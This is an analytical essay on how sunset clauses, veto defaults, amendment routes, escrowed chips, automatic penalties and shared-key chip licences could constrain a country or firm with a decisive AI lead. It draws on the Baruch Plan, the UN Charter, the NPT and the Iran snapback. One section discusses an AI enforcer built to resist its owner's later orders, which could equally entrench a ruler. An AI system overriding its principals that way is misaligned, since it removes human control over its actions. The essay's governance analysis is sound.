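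Each side wanted the other to begin with a step that would be hard to reverse. The Soviet Union could not take back information about its resources, and the United States could not quickly replace the bombs it destroyed. Dividing the bargain into stages, as Schelling suggested for charitable gifts, would not have solved this problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would still have had their bombs after the Soviet Union had revealed its secrets, so they would have been most tempted to renege when their own turn came.

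A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes, including mistrust and conflicts elsewhere in the world, were each enough to make it fail. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet government also wanted the publicity. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* adds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

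The offer does show that a government may consider giving up a monopoly it expects to lose, but a leader in AI might expect to keep its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a country's power. A leader that thinks its advantage will keep growing has less reason each year to trade it away.

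## Sunset triggers and amendment paths the first mover cannot block

While it still needs other people, a first mover might agree that some of its powers will end later, even if it would never give up its advantage once it had one. The value of such an agreement depends partly on what happens by default if the parties later fail to agree.

### Who gains when nobody agrees

A veto protects whatever happens by default. If a rule continues until someone changes it, an actor that benefits from it and has a veto can keep it forever by refusing every proposal. If the rule instead lapses unless the parties renew it, refusing every proposal ends it, so the beneficiary needs the others' consent to keep it.

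Suppose a rule lets a first mover decide alone what to do with its most advanced AI. An ally and a rival propose a new rule that would give them a say. All three must agree to any new rule and to any renewal of the old one. If the old rule lapses and nothing replaces it, the first mover has to switch off its most advanced AI. The other two would lose some useful services but gain a chance to catch up. The table shows what each outcome is worth per year to each of the three.

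| Outcome | First mover | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old rule continues | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| The new rule replaces it | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| The old rule lapses with no replacement | 30 | 22 | 15 |

If the old rule continues by default, the first mover rejects the new one and keeps 70. If the old rule lapses by default, the ally and the rival will not renew it, because each does better with no rule. The first mover could still veto the new rule, but it would then get 30, so it would rather accept the new rule and get 50.

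Expiry forces the first mover to bargain but doesn't determine the terms. The first mover could keep 61 and offer the ally 23 and the rival 16, and both would do slightly better by accepting than by letting the rule lapse. If renewal needed only one other party's consent, it could give the ally 23, keep 67 and leave the rival with 10. Bruges tried something similar when it offered special privileges to Cologne.

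The others must also be able to withstand a lapse. If their hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the AI, switching it off might leave the ally with 12 and the rival with 6. Both would then renew the old rule unchanged.

The first mover might also ignore the lapse. Let *k* be what it would lose by carrying on without authority, for example through sanctions, sabotage or its own staff refusing to cooperate. If the parties cannot agree, it gets 30 or 70 − *k*, whichever is larger. If *k* is 5, it gets 65 by ignoring the lapse, so it rejects the new rule. It does better under the new rule only if *k* is more than 20. If *k* is zero, the expiry date changes nothing. Charles I kept collecting customs duties without Parliament's authority, while William III needed new taxes and respected the dates on his grants.

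### Choosing what expires, and when

An expiry date on a limit can also help the first mover, which only has to wait for the limit to end. Expiry dates are therefore more useful to others when they apply to the first mover's powers and the limits on it continue by default. Pinochet's term as president, for example, would end unless the other commanders and the voters extended it.

A fixed sunset date is hard to dispute, but nobody knows how capable AI will be by that date. If it is ten years away, it may come long after the first mover has made itself safe from punishment. An event, such as AI taking over most AI research, would track the technology more closely, but someone has to decide whether it has happened. The first mover has the best evidence and the strongest reason to deny it. Anthropic has twice redefined the level of ability that triggers some of its commitments. An agreement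 could end a power on a fixed date or at the event, whichever comes first. Hiding the event would then let the first mover keep the power only until that date.

The default also matters when inspectors certify whether the event has occurred. If a power continues until they certify that it has, the first mover gains by keeping them out. The first mover has a reason to let them in if the power instead lapses unless they certify every six months that the event has not occurred. The first mover must not be able to appoint or dismiss the inspectors, and other countries would have to accept that inspectors may sometimes be too cautious.

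Parties will probably want a way to postpone the expiry in case it falls during a war or an epidemic. But a first mover could then declare an emergency whenever its powers were about to end. To prevent this, the agreement could allow only one short extension and require the consent of parties that gain nothing from it.

Countries could make a lapse bearable by preparing a replacement in advance, such as an international body that would take over the systems and keep essential services running.

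The expiry clause also needs protection. If the first mover can repeal the clause more easily than it can win a renewal, it will repeal the clause. In 1716, members of Parliament lengthened their own terms by passing an ordinary law. Removing the expiry date should therefore require at least the same consents as renewing the power. An unchangeable date would protect better against the first mover, but nobody could correct it if it were badly chosen.

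### Whose consent a change needs

Others can also limit a first mover's power by changing the rules without its consent. Four existing arrangements show how differently consent can work.

| Route | Who can start it | Whose consent it needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, ordinary amendment | Two thirds of the General Assembly | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Any permanent member |
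| UN Charter, review conference | Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Security Council members | The same as for an ordinary amendment | Any permanent member, but only after the conference |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, extension in 1995 | The treaty itself required a conference | A majority of members | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, amendment | One third of members can demand a conference | A majority, including every recognised nuclear power in the treaty and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Any of those powers or board members |
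| US Constitution, through Congress | Two thirds of both houses | Three quarters of the states | Either house |
| US Constitution, through a convention | Two thirds of state legislatures | The convention, then three quarters of the states | Nobody, if Congress calls the convention as it must |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Any country taking part in the nuclear deal | Nobody's | Nobody |

### The review conference that never met

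The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its main decisions. According to Finkelstein's *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, most of the other founding members resented this, and their concern led to a promise of review. If no review conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on that session's agenda.

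The proposal came up on schedule in 1955. Sharei recounts in *Reviving Article 109* that the Assembly voted to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". In the Security Council, the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained, but the measure still passed because the veto does not apply to calling a conference. The Assembly then set up a committee to choose a date. It renewed the committee's mandate six times by 1965, and in 1967 it kept the committee going with no deadline for a report. Heba Aly, who directs a campaign for such a conference, points out in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that it has still not met.

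The 1945 promise set a date only for discussing a review of the United Nations Charter, which would stay in force whatever happened. Even if the review conference had met, any permanent member could have blocked its proposals under Article 109 by refusing to ratify them, so the smaller countries could force the great powers to discuss changes but not to accept them.

Sharei answers that permanent members do sometimes ratify changes they have opposed. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. All four had ratified the change by August 1965, partly because the UN had more than doubled in size and holding out alone would have been embarrassing. But the new seats were temporary, and the veto was unchanged. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*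 enlarged two councils and adjusted the number of votes needed, without ending any country's privilege. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, thinks a conference could be worthwhile even if amendment is unlikely, because it would put the permanent members under public pressure. The enlargement of 1963 suggests that such pressure works best on changes that take little power from them.

### The nuclear bargain of 1995

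The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five of its members as nuclear powers. The others gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union, its main drafters, wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Graham explains in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that Italy, West Germany and others did not want to bind themselves forever in such an unpredictable field. The two sides compromised on a conference after 25 years, where members would decide by majority whether the extension would be indefinite or for one or more fixed periods.

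The drafters did not say what would happen if the conference made no decision. India and Nigeria spoke of the treaty expiring in 1995. Graham, general counsel of the US arms control agency, argued in 1989 that the treaty would continue. He also thought the conference could not attach new conditions without using the much harder amendment procedure. If he was right, the nuclear powers had little to fear from deadlock, and their critics had less leverage than they believed.

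At the 1995 conference, Malaysia and several other countries proposed extending the treaty for rolling 25-year periods. A South African official had suggested 15-year periods, each needing a positive vote to begin, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. Either plan would have given non-nuclear members a regular occasion to ask whether the nuclear powers were disarming.

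But Canada had been collecting signatures for indefinite extension and, according to the Acronym Institute, had them from more than half the members by the third week. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, then got the delegates to accept, without a vote, that a majority existed. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate insists that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result.

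In return, the non-nuclear members received a package that included stronger five-yearly reviews, a plan to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by September 1996, and support for a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

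The non-nuclear members traded their one strong bargaining position for promises they could not enforce. They did so partly because many of them feared the treaty's end as much as the nuclear powers did, since it would have freed their neighbours to build bombs.

Graham also argues that a fixed end date might have led members to prepare to build weapons as soon as the treaty ran out. Countries that had agreed to slow down AI until a certain day would likewise have reason to get ready to race the next morning. This is another reason to put expiry dates on one party's privileges and not on restraints that everybody shares.

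### A way round Congress

At the Philadelphia Convention in 1787, George Mason of Virginia objected that a draft of the US Constitution let Congress control every amendment. If Congress became oppressive, he argued, the people would never get the amendments they needed. The delegates therefore added another route to Article V. If two thirds of the state legislatures ask for a convention to propose amendments, Congress "shall call" one. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that this wording left Congress no choice.

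The states have never used this route, and Congress proposed all 27 amendments. Congress would count the states' applications and decide whether state legislatures or state conventions ratified the result, so it would keep some influence over a procedure designed to bypass it.

The threat of a convention still probably helped bring about the direct election of senators, though many states had also found ways to let voters choose their senators in practice. The Senate, whose members the state legislatures chose, resisted direct elections for years. By 1912 more than two dozen states had asked for a convention on the subject, and that year Congress proposed the amendment itself. A body that can block its own reform has more reason to compromise if others can write the reform without it.

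Article V also contains one protection with an end date and one without. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment of that clause before then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day it could. States that wanted the trade to continue would have needed a new amendment. Several slaveholding states supported the ban, which made the deadline easier to keep. Article V also guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it. This guarantee has no end date, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California.

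### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closest to solving the problem of the veto. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but Western governments expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default after a reported breach. As Patell and Guest describe, any country in the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the relief, and no other member could veto their return.

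Countries could still dispute who had the right to trigger the return of sanctions. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to bring UN sanctions back in 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members replied that the United States no longer took part in the deal, and the Council treated the attempt as having no effect.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim when they began the process of restoring sanctions in August 2025, about seven weeks before their power to do so expired. Only four Council members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. The default had worked as its designers intended, but it settled only the legal position. Iran's losses depended on which countries enforced the sanctions, just as *k* in the earlier example depends on who is willing to punish the first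 mover.

### A convention before the lead is secure

In *Idea*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) proposes a sunset trigger of sorts for AI. The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for a month when an "intelligence explosion" is about to begin, meaning a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including in AI itself. Leading experts would decide when that point had arrived, guided by tests of AI ability and data on investment and the economy.

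During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on issues like new weapons, space resources, and protecting democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models.

The threshold has to come early enough that other countries can still threaten the leader, for instance by refusing to supply essential equipment, but late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting. There may be little time between those points. If a convention takes weeks to organise and AI improves very fast, the delegates could arrive too late. MacAskill suggests that countries could agree on the arrangements beforehand and begin the pause as soon as the experts announce that the threshold has been reached.

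The leader gives up little under MacAskill's plan, which makes it easier to accept. A country that is six months ahead would still be five months ahead after pausing alone for a month, and would lose none of its lead if its rivals paused too. But development resumes by default if the convention fails, so the United States can reject any treaty it dislikes and lose almost nothing. MacAskill also expects the United States to make the final decisions in practice.

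Reversing the default, so that development stayed paused until the convention approved a treaty, would give the other delegates more power. But a country that hoped to catch up would then gain by stalling. A compromise would let development resume for six months at a time with the approval of most delegates, including some from countries that do not depend on the United States.

MacAskill mentions that AI researchers could help enforce the promise by agreeing among themselves to continue working after the threshold only if the United States kept it. The United States would then have more to lose by breaking it, provided that companies still need human researchers when the threshold is reached.

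### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest consider using escrow, in which an independent party holds assets and returns them only if their owner keeps its promise. If the first mover gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait for them and break its promise the next day. Returning them several years after the first mover reaches some level of AI ability would at least give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

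They suggest computer chips as an asset that could stay in escrow indefinitely. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would lose little while it kept its promise, which makes this easier to accept than handing over money.

Escrow weakens if the first mover keeps building at home. Suppose it has 10 million chips, half of them abroad. If it then adds 10 million at home, the share abroad falls to a quarter, and losing those chips would hurt much less. The agreement would have to fix the share of chips abroad instead of the number, and inspectors would have to find every large data centre to verify that share. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful,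 such as treasured historical artefacts, though the threat of losing artefacts seems very unlikely to stop a government from pursuing world domination.

The first mover could also try to take the chips back by force. A host ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack would make this harder, because the first mover would have to strike its intended victim and the host at the same moment. But the host could also threaten to destroy the chips for its own purposes. Spreading them across several countries would reduce what any one country could demand.

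### Penalties that nobody has to order

Patell and Guest also discuss automatic penalties. If sensors detected that the United States had launched a first strike (an attack intended to prevent retaliation), a switch could cut the power to its military data centres. Like the Iranian sanctions, the penalty would not depend on other governments agreeing to act.

False alarms are a serious danger. Suppose the annual chance of a real first strike is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of them. If it also gives a false alarm in one peaceful year out of 200, about five out of every six alarms will be false. Requiring two independent systems to agree would reduce the share of false alarms to about one in 40. But an enemy that wanted to disable American defences might fool both systems at once, and then their errors would not be independent. Patell and Guest think that forging a properly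 authenticated message would be difficult, but that faking signals for radar or earthquake sensors might be easier than hiding a real attack from them.

A person or body could be given the power to cancel a false alarm, as the Security Council could have voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, but the first mover would then try to control that person or body. If nobody could cancel a false alarm, a technical fault could leave a country defenceless. Locking the data centres for a few days at first, and for longer only if inspectors confirmed the attack, would make mistakes less harmful. It would also be less of a deterrent to a real aggressor that expected to win within those few days.

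An automatic penalty covers only the systems that contain it, so a first mover could build new AI without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such a project could trigger the penalty. That would work only if inspectors found the project before it was finished, because once it was finished, the first mover might no longer need its older systems.

### An enforcer that could keep the ruler in power

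AI might make some of these penalties much harder to escape. A system could follow a fixed instruction to remove its owner's powers on a certain date, even if the owner then ordered it not to. Unlike the officers who deserted James II, it would not need courage, and the owner could not bribe it.

But a system able to do this could also keep its owner in power forever, because that would require the same abilities and the same resistance to later orders, with only the instructions changed. Hobbes argued that a judge set above the sovereign would be a new sovereign. Similarly, an AI that could overrule a first mover would be the new ruler, and whoever wrote its instructions would have decided in advance how it ruled.

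A weaker enforcer would be less dangerous. For example, AI chips could stop working each month unless at least three of five governments signed a new licence. A first mover with only one of the five signing keys could not renew the licence alone, and no single rival could switch the chips off. The chips would stop by default, so no AI would need power over anyone. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce rules on AI might take several years to develop.

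The first mover could respond by breaking the locks or making chips without them. Preventing that would require inspectors, and possibly force, so a powerful enforcer would again be needed. Three of the governments could also agree to share the first mover's privileges and keep renewing the licence for ever, to everyone else's detriment. Choosing keyholders with conflicting interests would make such a deal less likely, but would also make three signatures harder to get in an emergency.

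### What a first mover might agree to

A first mover will not accept every device for the same reason, and each reason can disappear.

| Device | Why a first mover might accept it | How the reason could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on its powers | It needs money, chips or allies now | It can do without them when the date comes |
| Event trigger | It thinks the event is unlikely or far away | The event approaches |
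| Amendment without its consent | Its leaders doubt their own judgment or fear their successors | They grow more confident, or expect to stay in power |
| Convention at a threshold | A month's pause costs little and calms its rivals | Its lead is too short to spare a month, or too secure to need calm |
| Chips held abroad | It fears an attack, and can go on using the chips | It can defend itself and has enough chips at home |
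| Automatic penalty | It fears an attack that milder promises would not prevent | It can defend itself, or has built systems without the switch |
| Licence with shared keys | It fears that someone at home will seize the AI | That person is already in charge |

Event triggers may be the easiest to negotiate, because the parties can disagree about how likely the event is. In the earlier example, the first mover would lose 20 a year under the new rule and the rival would gain 12. Suppose the new rule took effect only if some event occurred. A first mover that put the chance of the event at 10 per cent would expect to lose 2 a year on average. A rival that put it at 60 per cent would expect to gain about 7, and might offer something valuable now in exchange.

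This is also why a first mover might later try to escape the agreement, as OpenAI did with its profit cap once the cap began to matter. Anyone who gives a first mover something in return for an event trigger should therefore settle, before the event looks likely, who can enforce the trigger.
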